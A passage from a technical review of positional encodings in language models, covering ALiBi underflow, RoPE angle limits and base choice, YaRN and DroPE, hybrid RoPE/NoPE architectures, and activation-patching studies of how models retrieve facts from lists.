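Schröder and colleagues give a threshold of −92.19 for bf16, a 16-bit format common in training. With a slope of 1/2 and a content score of 0, the limit is 92.19 / 0.5 = 184.4, so the head cannot attend to tokens 185 or more places back. A content score of 10 raises that cutoff only to 205 places. With a slope of 1/256 and a content score of 0, the head can attend to tokens up to about 23,600 places back.

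Schröder and colleagues list slightly shorter distances, for example 175 for a slope of 1/2, because they used a threshold of −87.34, at which numbers begin to lose precision but are not yet zero.

Heads with steep slopes therefore cannot attend to most of a long input. In a layer with 16 heads, a query at position 2,048 loses a calculated 35.6% of its attention weights to underflow. Measurements in the three pretrained models closely matched the predicted curve.

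Losing these weights hardly matters, because they were already negligible. A weight just above the bf16 threshold is about $10^{-40}$ of the weight at distance zero. Schröder and colleagues tested a remedy called clamping, which stops the penalty at −87 to prevent underflow. The clamped weights are still only about $10^{-38}$, and clamping had no measurable benefit, even though the models were trained with it from the start. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that underflow might matter more in training, where a weight of zero passes no gradient back. A weight of $10^{-38}$ passes back almost none either. The main obstacle to attending to distant tokens is the linear penalty, which makes their weights negligible long before they become zero.

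### Replacing the linear penalty

Schröder and colleagues tried several changes to ALiBi in models with 148 million parameters, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens:

- Log-scaled distances replace $D$ with $\log(D+1)$, which turns the weight factor from $e^{-mD}$ into $(D+1)^{-m}$. With a slope of 1/2, a token 1,000 places back then keeps a factor of 0.03 instead of $e^{-500}$.
- Explicit slopes assign each head a range, from 32 tokens for the steepest head to 8,192 for the shallowest. In combination with log-scaled distances, the slope is $9.2/\log(\delta+1)$ for a range of $\delta$ tokens, so the factor falls to about 1/10,000 at that distance.
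- Soft capping replaces each content score $A$ with $50\tanh(A/50)$, which keeps it between −50 and 50.

The table shows scores averaged over five training runs. "Beyond" means distances from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

| Encoding | Passkey, within training length | Passkey, beyond | Needle, within training length | Needle, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| ALiBi, clamped | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
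| Log-scaled distances | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Explicit slopes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Log-scaled distances and explicit slopes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| The same with soft capping | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| RoPE | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Combining all three changes raised passkey retrieval beyond the training length from 0.05 to 0.98. The needle test was harder, perhaps partly because the password appears once in the document but twice in the passkey prompt.

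Neither log-scaled distances nor explicit slopes worked well alone. Log scaling with the standard slopes leaves even the steepest head with only a mild preference for nearby tokens, and retrieval seems to need strongly local heads as well as far-reaching ones. Removing the steepest head from every layer of the ordinary ALiBi model reduced all retrieval scores to zero. Removing the shallowest head lowered passkey retrieval within the training length from 0.80 to 0.34, while removing the middle one lowered it only to 0.75. The induction circuit would explain this pattern, since it needs both a local head and a far-reaching one.

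Information can travel through several layers, so a model can use tokens beyond the range of any single head. In another test, Schröder and colleagues chose slopes so steep that no head could attend to tokens more than about 512 places back. These models still scored 0.85 on passkey retrieval within the training length of 2,048 tokens.

RoPE's scores of zero may not be typical of large RoPE models. Its score was low even within the training length, and Schröder and colleagues suspect that small models with little training benefit more from ALiBi's preference for recent tokens. A developer choosing an encoding by prediction loss would have picked RoPE, the worst one for retrieval, because its loss was the lowest in the table, at 2.842 compared with 2.846 for ALiBi and 2.856 for the version with all three changes.

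### Angles that RoPE never covers in training

RoPE has no distance at which a weight must vanish, but long inputs rotate some coordinate pairs to angles that the model never encountered in training. With a base of 10,000 and 128 coordinates per head, the slowest of the 64 pairs turns by

$$g_{64} = 10000^{-126/128} \approx 0.000115 \text{ radians}$$

per token. A full turn takes $2\pi/g_{64}$, or about 54,000 tokens. During training on inputs of 4,096 tokens, this pair covers only 27 degrees of the circle. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, it reaches 108 degrees.

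The fast pairs do not have this problem, because they pass through every angle many times in training. With these settings, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens. The other 18 include the slow pairs that Barbero and colleagues found to carry most of the content matching. If the query and key arrows in the slowest pair start in line, their contribution to the score falls to zero after a quarter turn, when the tokens are about 13,600 positions apart. Beyond that distance the contribution becomes negative, so a good match in content lowers the score.

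*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports that, within the training length, queries and keys form two tight, separate clusters, which makes attention sinks possible. On longer inputs, the extra rotation damages this arrangement, so the head mixes in tokens it would otherwise have ignored.

### Limits that remain after training on long inputs

Training on longer inputs would cover the missing angles but would probably not remove every problem. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris et al., 2026) proves that, as the context grows, a RoPE head gradually stops favoring nearby positions over much more distant ones. It also gradually stops ranking tokens consistently, so a key that scores higher than another at one position may score lower at a different position. The probability of each failure approaches 50%.

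Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, explain the second failure by dividing the score into slow and fast parts. In their illustration, the query "country" should favor the key "France" over the key "chair". Suppose the slow pairs give "France" a steady lead of 1 point. The fast pairs add a fluctuation that averages roughly zero over all distances and looks approximately like random noise. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that "chair" comes out ahead at a randomly chosen distance is

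$$P(\text{reversal}) \approx \Phi(-1/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 2% for $\sigma=0.5$, 16% for $\sigma=1$ and 42% for $\sigma=5$. In a longer context, more pairs turn far enough to count as fast, so the steady lead shrinks and the noise grows. Once no steady lead remains, the chance is 50%.

Relying more on slow pairs makes the ranking of tokens more stable, but it also makes neighboring positions harder to tell apart. A pair that turns 0.0001 radians per token changes its contribution by at most 0.01% of its maximum when a key moves one place. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, beyond some context length either the ranking of two keys reverses too often or moving the keys by one place changes their comparison too little.

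These proofs need strong assumptions. Du and colleagues consider only the length of the context, not its content. According to Wu and colleagues, that analysis also assumes regular patterns in the queries and keys, whereas trained models give some pairs of coordinates much longer vectors than others. Wu and colleagues' proof allows any fixed query and key, but it covers a single comparison in a single head that rotates all its coordinates. It also treats every distance in the window as equally likely, and the limit depends on how many reversals one tolerates.

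The theorem therefore does not give a maximum context length for a whole model. A model can use some heads to match content and others to track positions, as Barbero and colleagues and Urrutia and colleagues observed. In experiments by Du and colleagues, using several heads and layers did not overcome the problem, so this specialization may reduce the problem without eliminating it.

Wu and colleagues also adjusted the strength or rotation of the fast pairs in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training. Accuracy rose in 63% of 49 task settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama, by up to 25 points. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of several adjustments using the same examples on which they reported accuracy. Their measurements suggest that unstable rankings are the bigger weakness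 in reasoning tasks, while poor discrimination between positions matters more when a model has to retrieve one of several similar items.

### Changing the base

The simplest remedy for long distances is a larger base. At Llama 3's value of 500,000, the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn and covers less than 5 degrees in 32,768 tokens, so content matching works over much longer distances. But Du and colleagues prove that raising the base makes positions harder to distinguish, and that no base preserves both content matching and the ability to distinguish positions as the context grows. Oka and colleagues (2026) found in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that a larger base improved interpolation within the range of lengths a model had learned but made extrapolation beyond it worse.

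A smaller base also avoids unfamiliar angles, but by speeding up the rotation so that training covers a full turn. At a base of 500, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,900 tokens, so training on 4,096 tokens covers every angle. This does not ensure that a model can use long inputs. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that models with too small a base can keep a low perplexity on long inputs while losing the ability to retrieve distant information. The paper attributes this loss to the fact that the extra attention a head gives to similar tokens over random ones shrinks with distance. It also derives a minimum base for each context length.

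Developers who want long contexts therefore usually choose a large base and include long texts in training. The theory gives a reason not to make the base larger than the context requires.

### Scaling the rotations with YaRN

Developers can also slow down the rotations after training. If a model trained on 4,096 tokens must read 16,384, the scaling factor is $s=4$. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every rotation speed by 4, so the slowest pair again stays within 27 degrees. But the fastest pair now turns only a quarter of a radian per token. If its arrows point the same way at one position, moving the key one place now reduces the pair's contribution by 3% instead of 46%, which makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart.

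YaRN, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats fast and slow pairs differently. The new speed of pair $r$ is

$$g'_r = \left[(1-\kappa_r)\,\frac1s + \kappa_r\right] g_r,$$

where $\kappa_r$ rises from 0 for the slowest pairs to 1 for the fastest. The fastest pairs therefore keep their speed and the slowest ones turn at $1/s$ of it. Another method, NTK-aware scaling, also changes the slow pairs most but moves between the two extremes along a different curve.

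YaRN alone does not make distant text usable. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a RoPE model without further training and tested inputs of up to twice the training length. Perplexity stayed constant, but needle retrieval was about as poor as when the input was cut to the training length.

They attribute this to the slow pairs. At a distance of 100 tokens, scaling with $s=2$ reduces the slowest pair's angle from 0.7 to 0.3 degrees, which hardly matters. At 4,000 tokens, it reduces the angle from 26 to 13 degrees, and medium-speed pairs can change by more. Heads that match content learned their weights with the old angles, so their attention shifts most at long distances.

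*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives a more favorable account of scaling. Scaling should work when the distances between related tokens grow in proportion to the length of the text, and the paper finds that this is approximately true of natural language. For example, a name and its next mention may be further apart in a long novel than in a short article. Scaling can fail when the distance stays fixed, as it does between a token and the one before it.

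The two accounts are compatible if perplexity mostly reflects common relationships that do extend to longer inputs, while a needle test depends on finding one exact match far away in the text. Gelberg and colleagues also tested YaRN without the additional training on long texts that normally comes with it, so their result does not apply to models that have had that training. Operators can still turn YaRN on or change its scaling factor at deployment, so two copies of the same model may handle position differently.

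### Removing RoPE after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that trains a model with RoPE as usual, removes the rotations from every layer, and then briefly continues training at the original context length. The result is a NoPE model that learned token order with the help of RoPE.

RoPE helps early in training because an untrained NoPE model has little positional signal to learn from. The initial token vectors are small and nearly alike, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly. Gelberg and colleagues prove that similar vectors remain similar in later layers, which limits the gradient toward any positional pattern. If the input repeats one token, the gradients for the query and key matrices are exactly zero. From the first training step, RoPE makes attention scores vary with the distance between tokens. At the start of training, the measured gradients toward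 previous-token heads were larger with RoPE than with NoPE, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

Three models were each trained for 16,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens. The model trained with RoPE throughout had a lower perplexity than the one trained without positional encoding (NoPE) throughout. The third model, trained with RoPE for 14,000 steps and without it for the last 2,000, matched the RoPE model. So most of NoPE's disadvantage at this scale comes from training without positional encoding rather than from running without it.

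Without training on long texts, the DroPE models could also retrieve needles from inputs twice as long as those in training, where RoPE-scaling methods did much worse. Gelberg and colleagues report similar gains in existing models of up to 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that RoPE itself limits a model's ability to use longer inputs. The softmax still spreads attention over more tokens as the input grows, though, so removing RoPE should let a model handle longer inputs but not unlimited ones.

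## Comparisons of pretrained language models

Gelberg and colleagues found that removing RoPE can let a model retrieve facts from longer inputs. Removing it from only some layers also seems to change how a model finds those facts. Enouen and Galhotra compared 22 open language models and found that those with RoPE in every layer relied more on a fact's place in a list, while hybrids relied more on its content. A controlled comparison of three small models showed the same shift, along with better results on some retrieval tasks and worse results on others.

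### Retrieval by place and by content

Suppose a prompt lists which object is in which box and asks where the cup is. A model could work out that the cup is fourth in the list and then read off the fourth box, or it could look for the box linked to the word "cup". Both methods give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated the methods by copying activations (the vectors inside the model) from one prompt into another, a technique called activation patching that Enouen and Galhotra also used.

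Take an original prompt that puts the map in box B, the hat in C, the pen in A and the cup in D, in that order, and asks where the cup is. The correct answer is D. A second prompt starts with the hat in box A and asks where the hat is. The researchers run the second prompt up to the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. They copy the vectors of the last few tokens, insert them at the same point in the original prompt, and let the model finish. The result depends on what those vectors contain:

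- If the model answers B, it used the positional mechanism. The vectors contained the place "first", and B is the first box in the original list.
- If it answers C, it used the lexical mechanism. The vectors contained the word "hat", and the hat is in C in the original list.
- If it answers A, it used the reflexive mechanism. The vectors contained a pointer to the answer A itself, which the model then found in the original list.
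- If it still answers D, the patch had no effect.

The lexical mechanism resembles an induction head, since both use a word to find what followed its earlier occurrence. The reflexive mechanism is less intuitive, but the causal mask makes it necessary. If the question "Who loves pie?" follows "Ann loves pie" in a prompt, the vector for "Ann" cannot contain information about "pie", because "pie" comes later. The model therefore has to identify "Ann" as the answer in an earlier step and carry forward a pointer to that word.

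The choice of layer matters because vectors copied after the model has retrieved its answer already contain A, which makes every result look reflexive. Enouen and Galhotra checked for this with second prompts whose answer did not appear in the original list. If a patched model still gave that answer, the copied vectors must have already contained it. The researchers therefore chose the last layer before this happened.

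They summarize each model with the positional ratio,

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R},$$

where $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the shares of positional, lexical and reflexive results. For Qwen2.5 72B these were 46.0%, 8.4% and 16.4%, which gives a ratio of 1.85. The ratio leaves out patches with no effect and those that produced some other answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. When Gemma 2 2B was given a 20-entry list, the positional mechanism dominated at both ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of results in the middle. There the model often picked a neighboring entry, and the other two mechanisms became more important. This resembles the lost-in-the-middle effect. All nine models use RoPE in every layer, so the study could not compare encodings.

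### The survey of 22 models

Enouen and Galhotra added models with hybrid encodings. They tested 13 all-RoPE models and nine hybrids on 29 tasks, with 1,000 prompt pairs per task and 20 entries in each list.

| Family | Encoding | Sizes tested | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | RoPE | 3B to 72B | 0.82 to 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | RoPE | 8B and 70B | 0.59 and 1.05 |
| Gemma 2 | RoPE, half the layers local | 2B to 27B | 0.65 to 0.98 |
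| Qwen3 | RoPE | 1.7B to 14B | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Command R7B | RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global ones | 7B | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 | RoPE, NoPE in every fourth layer | 3B | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | RoPE with a different base in local and global layers | 4B to 27B | 0.34 to 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 | RoPE in local layers, p-RoPE in global ones | 2B to 31B | 0.28 to 0.38 |

The ratio was at least 0.59 in every all-RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The most common of the three mechanisms was the positional one in every all-RoPE model, and either the lexical or the reflexive one in every hybrid.

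This is a difference of degree. In nine of the 13 all-RoPE models, lexical and reflexive results together outnumbered positional ones. The models on either side of the dividing line also had very similar results. Llama 3.1 8B gave 24.1% positional and 23.1% lexical results, and Command R7B gave 21.8% and 23.8%.

The separation appears only when all the tasks are pooled, and the models rank differently on some individual tasks. Many patches were also uninformative. In Gemma 4 12B, 40% had no effect, so that model's ratio is based on only about half of its samples.

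### Other differences between the models

The survey is correlational, because model families also differ in training data, context length and fine-tuning. Seven of the nine hybrids are Gemma models, so something else about Google's training might have lowered their ratios. Gemma 2, also from Google, falls in the RoPE group, which is evidence against a simple company effect, but Google changed more than the encoding between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

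The grouping is debatable. Gemma 2 counts as a RoPE model although half its layers use sliding windows, and Gemma 3 counts as a hybrid although every layer uses RoPE. Command R7B and SmolLM3, the only models in the survey with NoPE layers, have the highest ratios among the hybrids, which is the opposite of what we would expect if removing RoPE were the main cause of low ratios. Gemma 3's large RoPE base in its global layers doesn't explain its low ratios either, because Qwen2.5 uses the same base throughout and has some of the highest ratios.

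The ratio also varies with model size. Llama 3.1's ratio rises by 0.46 from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, far more than the gap of 0.06 between the two groups, while Gemma 3's ratio falls with size. But size cannot explain the overall separation, which also appears between models of equal size. For example, at 27 billion parameters, Gemma 2 has a ratio of 0.98 and Gemma 3 has a ratio of 0.34.

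Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that combine attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Granite-4.0-H 1B uses NoPE in all its attention layers but had a ratio of 0.60, just inside the RoPE range. Nearly half of its results fit none of the three mechanisms, so the ratio may not describe such models well.

Models with the same positional encoding can differ widely in how many retrieval heads they have. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) counted these heads, which attend from the point where the answer begins back to the relevant fact, in four RoPE models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He found 47 in Llama 3.1 and 87 in OLMo-2, although both use a base of 500,000. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42. The base therefore does not determine the number of retrieval heads, and comparing model families cannot show what does.

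### Three matched models

To isolate the encoding, Enouen and Galhotra turned to models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Each has 665 million parameters and 30 layers, and each learned from 100 billion tokens in sequences of about 16,000 tokens (16K). The three designs are:

- an all-RoPE model, in which every layer attends to the whole input
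- a windowed RoPE model, in which every second layer can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens
- a hybrid with the same windows, but with RoPE only in the local layers and NoPE in the global ones

The table shows the results of patching on the Boxes task. The last column gives the accuracy of a probe, described below, that predicts an entry's place in the list.

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Positional ratio | List-position probe |
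|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-RoPE | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% |
| Windowed RoPE | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 0.40 | 91.6% |
| Hybrid | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 0.14 | 82.7% |

Sliding windows alone did not lower the ratio, but combining them with NoPE in the global layers cut it to less than half the all-RoPE model's ratio. After further training on 32K sequences, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13. All of these are low compared with the survey's ratios because the Boxes task strongly favors lexical retrieval, so only the differences between the models are informative.

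This is causal evidence, since the models share their data and training settings. But each design had only one training run, so part of the difference could be chance. The experiment also lacks a fourth design with NoPE in every second layer but no sliding windows, so it can't show whether removing RoPE lowers the ratio by itself or only in combination with windows. The result also doesn't explain Gemma 3, which resembles the windowed RoPE model but has a low ratio.

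Experiments by Qiao and colleagues suggest why the encoding of the global layers matters so much. They used smaller models (217 million parameters) that alternated global layers with local or recurrent ones. Limiting the global layers to about 2,048 tokens made the models much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text, while applying the same limit to the other layers had almost no effect. Long-distance retrieval therefore happened mainly in the global layers, which in the hybrid are the layers without RoPE.

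### Weaker information about list position

Enouen and Galhotra looked for the cause of the shift with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. One probe predicted an entry's place among the 20 in the list. Its accuracy was 94.8% for the all-RoPE model and 82.7% for the hybrid, compared with 5% for guessing. Another probe predicted which object was in the box and was about 99% accurate for all three models. So the hybrid had weaker information about an entry's place but not about the object.

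They suggest that neither type of layer in the hybrid can easily determine an entry's position in the list. The local layers have exact distances but a range of only 128 tokens, which is shorter than even a 20-entry list at about seven tokens per entry. The global layers can attend to the whole list but have to infer order without explicit positions.

This explanation is plausible, but the probe alone can't confirm it. The architecture probably caused the weaker signal, since nothing else differed between the models, but the weaker signal might not have caused the shift to lexical retrieval. The probe could still identify the place of most entries in the hybrid, so much of the information remained available. Enouen and Galhotra propose testing the explanation by varying the window size. If they are right, smaller windows should strengthen the shift and larger ones should weaken it.

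### A trade-off in retrieval

Hybrids often score higher on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-input tasks that includes several versions of the needle test. Enouen and Galhotra checked whether the matched hybrid was better at every kind of retrieval. They also built their own task, which puts four keys in a long text. Each key is four words long and paired with a seven-digit number, and the model has to give the number for the key it is asked about. The table shows accuracy at 16K.

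| Task | All-RoPE | Windowed RoPE | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 47.1% | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Find all values for one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
| Find values for several keys | 35.0% | 38.4% | 85.7% |
| Question answering | 38.7% | 36.7% | 43.4% |
| Variable tracking and word counts | 16.9% | 18.5% | 17.5% |
| Choose one of four keys, no shared words | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
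| Choose one of four keys, one shared word | 90.8% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Choose one of four keys, two shared words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Choose one of four keys, three shared words | 70.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% |

The hybrid was far better when it had to return several values and worse when it had to choose between competing keys. When the keys shared two words, its accuracy was 27.2 points below the all-RoPE model's. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both results to the shift in mechanism, since a model that searches by content should find relevant content easily but confuse similar keys.

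The sliding windows account for part of this loss. At 16K with two shared words, the windowed RoPE model scored 9.2 points below the all-RoPE model. At 32K, the all-RoPE model scored 82.6%, the windowed RoPE model 57.4%, and the model with RoPE removed from some layers 46.8%, so most of the decline was present in the windowed model that kept RoPE in every layer.

The types of error still partly support the explanation. At 32K, about half of the windowed RoPE model's errors contained none of the four numbers and were mostly repetitive text. The all-RoPE model gave a competing key's number in about 15% of its answers, compared with 22% for the windowed RoPE model and 44% for the hybrid. Most of the increase in these errors therefore came with the removal of RoPE.

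Other results fit the explanation less well. One of the hybrid's largest gains on RULER was in a task that also requires choosing among competing keys. All the evidence linking mechanism to performance comes from three models, so some other effect of the architecture could be responsible for both.

The size of the overall gain is also uncertain. Qiao and colleagues had measured 47.2% for the all-RoPE model, almost the same as in the new test, but only 52.9% for the hybrid, compared with 58.3% in the new test. The gain was therefore about 6 points in their test and 11 in the new one. On short tasks, they found almost no difference between the hybrid and the windowed RoPE model, which averaged 41.32% and 41.31%.

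### RoPE and NoPE layers in larger models

In *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (2025), Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues at Cohere compared encodings in models of 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 750 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. The pure NoPE model had a higher validation loss (1.58) than the RoPE model (1.52). It gave the needle a larger share of attention than the RoPE model did but scored lower on the needle test, so a large share of attention does not guarantee a correct answer.

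The researchers then trained a model that alternated RoPE and NoPE layers, without sliding windows. The two layer types developed different roles without special training. NoPE layers attended strongly to the needle, while RoPE layers gave it almost no attention and concentrated on recent tokens. On needle tests with 128,000 tokens, the alternating model scored 8.04 out of 10 and the RoPE model scored 7.40.

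Increasing the RoPE base made the alternating model worse, although it usually helps pure RoPE models with long inputs. The comparison is controlled because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model with several bases. As the base rose from 10,000 to 4 million, the RoPE layers attended less to recent tokens, the NoPE layers' attention to the needle fell from 7.7% to 3.7%, and the needle score fell to 6.20. Limiting the RoPE layers to a window of 8,192 tokens had the opposite effect and raised the score to 9.56. Yang and colleagues conclude that RoPE layers that attend to distant tokens add noise that disrupts retrieval in the NoPE layers.

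The final comparison was between two models trained on 5 trillion tokens. One was a hybrid with three local RoPE layers, each with a window of 4,096 tokens, for every global NoPE layer. Training for both models included inputs of up to 128K tokens.

| Input length | RULER retrieval, RoPE | RULER retrieval, hybrid | RULER questions, RoPE | RULER questions, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.6 | 96.1 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
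| 64K | 89.1 | 92.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| 128K | 83.0 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 256K | 57.1 | 74.8 | 30.0 | 42.5 |

The hybrid's advantage grew with input length and was largest beyond the training length. This is good evidence that the design as a whole helps with long inputs, at close to the scale of models people use. But the two models differ in their windows, encoding and the base used during training, so the gain can't be credited to NoPE alone.

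RoPE also contributes to accuracy on long inputs in models that combine it with NoPE. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained models in which half the heads of each layer used RoPE and half used NoPE. The NoPE heads found the needle more often but spread their attention more widely. Adding random noise to the RoPE heads reduced accuracy on long inputs more than adding it to the NoPE heads. Liu, He and Qiu suggest that NoPE heads find the approximate location and RoPE heads filter out irrelevant material. In most of their tests, the best mixture had three RoPE heads for every NoPE head.

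Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of designs can change during training. After training on 4K inputs, hybrids with sliding windows handled longer inputs better than hybrids with linear attention. After further training on 32K inputs, the sliding-window hybrids did worse than the linear-attention ones. This training changed the sliding-window layers much more than the NoPE layers, even though the 128-token sliding window could not cover distant text. Enlarging the window to 2,048 tokens for this stage reduced the disadvantage. A comparison of encodings at one stage of training therefore might not hold for the finished model.

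### Learned positions

Most encodings assign positions by counting tokens. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REPO*, let the model choose the positions instead. In each attention head, a small network computes a position $z_i$ from the token's vector $h_i$, and RoPE then uses these positions in place of the ordinary ones:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R(z_j-z_i)\,k_j, \qquad z_i = f(h_i),$$

where $R$ is the RoPE rotation. Setting $z_i=i$ gives ordinary RoPE, while giving every token the same position gives NoPE. The learned positions can be fractions and don't have to follow the order of the text. Two related tokens 3,000 places apart can therefore get nearby positions. The causal mask still follows the original order.

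The researchers started from OLMo-2 models pretrained on 4 trillion tokens with RoPE, then trained each version on another 50 billion tokens. The REPO models kept RoPE in roughly the first third of their layers. The table shows accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model on needle tests, where most of the text is irrelevant.

| Encoding | Single needle | Several values | Competing keys | Several queries | Average |
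|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100.0% | 78.5% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 85.9% |
| NoPE | 83.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| Two RoPE layers, then one NoPE | 100.0% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| REPO | 100.0% | 89.3% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 91.3% |

REPO scored 5.4 points higher than RoPE on average, but only 0.8 points higher than the simple hybrid. In the 7-billion-parameter model, its advantage over RoPE shrank to 0.6 points, although RoPE already scored 97.3%, which left little room for improvement. On questions about tables, the gain was 2.3 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger one.

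The simple hybrid has no sliding windows, but it showed the same trade-off that Enouen and Galhotra found. It did better than RoPE with several values or queries and worse with competing keys. This suggests that NoPE layers contribute to the trade-off even without windows. However, the loss on competing keys was only 4 points, and REPO avoided it. REPO gives some stretches of text nearly constant positions, as in NoPE, and others steadily changing positions, as in RoPE. This may let the model ignore distance where it is unhelpful and still distinguish nearby tokens.

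The comparison is controlled, but all the versions began as RoPE models. The weak NoPE result therefore shows what happens when a trained model loses its positional encoding. A NoPE model trained from the start could do better or worse.

### The same trend under three encodings

The choice of encoding does not affect everything about how a model learns from context. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from books, varying the training context length from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on language understanding and closed-book questions, which provide no supporting documents, rose up to a context length of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens.

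The researchers argue that longer contexts reduce the need to store knowledge in a model's weights. A model with a longer context can ignore the extra text, so it never needs to store more than a model with a shorter context to reach the same accuracy, and it may be able to store less. In a control experiment, they filled long contexts with unrelated chunks of 512 tokens. Prediction error then stayed almost constant across context lengths, so the original pattern depended on useful distant text rather than on length.

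They repeated the main experiment with different encodings in the 259-million-parameter model. RoPE, ALiBi and LongRoPE, which rescales RoPE's rotations for longer inputs, all showed the same rise and fall. ALiBi's scores were somewhat lower overall, while LongRoPE's were close to RoPE's. This controlled comparison counts against the idea that the decline with long training contexts is specific to RoPE.

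The result is compatible with Enouen and Galhotra's because closed-book questions test what a model has stored, while patching tests how it finds something in its prompt. The null result covers a narrow range of encodings. LongRoPE is a variant of RoPE, and the LongRoPE models started from RoPE models trained on 512-token inputs. The experiment did not include NoPE or a hybrid, and Uzunoglu and colleagues did not compare how models with the three encodings respond to misleading documents.

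They did test misleading documents in another experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions preceded by eight documents. Models trained with more relevant documents answered better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the test documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The encoding was the same throughout, so the training data alone changed how strongly the models relied on their context. This is another reason not to attribute differences between model families to encoding without a matched comparison.

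### No measurements of safety behavior

None of these studies measured a safety behavior, such as refusal or obedience to the system prompt. The matched 665-million-parameter models had no instruction tuning, and Yang and colleagues left for future work the preference training that developers often use to shape refusals. The 22 models in the survey were instruction-tuned, but their tasks only involved retrieving entries from lists. The closest to a safety test was TruthfulQA, one of the multiple-choice tests Uzunoglu and colleagues used, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

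## Interventions inside trained models

Researchers can also study positional encoding by changing part of a trained model and measuring which abilities it loses. Several of these experiments examine the balance between contextual knowledge (information in the prompt) and parametric knowledge (information stored in the weights during training). Models with RoPE rely heavily on a few slowly rotating coordinates to use the prompt. A model retrained without RoPE seems to depend on those coordinates much less, so RoPE probably affects how a model uses its prompt more than whether it can use it.

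### Very large values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, found that a few coordinates of the queries and keys in RoPE models are far larger than the rest. They add up each coordinate over the whole input and call it massive if it exceeds five times the average for its head:

$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} Q_{s,h,d}^{2}}, \qquad M_{h,d} > 5 \cdot \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} M_{h,d'},$$

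where $Q_{s,h,d}$ is coordinate $d$ of the query that head $h$ computes for token $s$, and $D$ is the number of coordinates. The same definition applies to keys.

The large values appeared in every RoPE model examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and at similar coordinates in different heads. They did not appear in GPT-2, GPT-Neo or OPT, which use absolute position vectors, or in Jamba, which has no explicit positional encoding. They were also absent from the value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate. The models with and without RoPE also differ in age and training data, but the consistent split makes RoPE a plausible cause. The concentration is present before RoPE rotates the vectors, so training must have built it into the weights.

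To find out what the large values do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest coordinate of each query and key with an average while the model read the prompt. As a control, they replaced small coordinates instead. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Unmodified | Large values replaced | Small values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval | 100% | 0% to 9% | 100% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
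| AQUA (math problems) | 53.5% | 9.7% | 53.9% |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Facts about sports | 95.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Facts about art | 93.5% | 64.0% | 93.0% |
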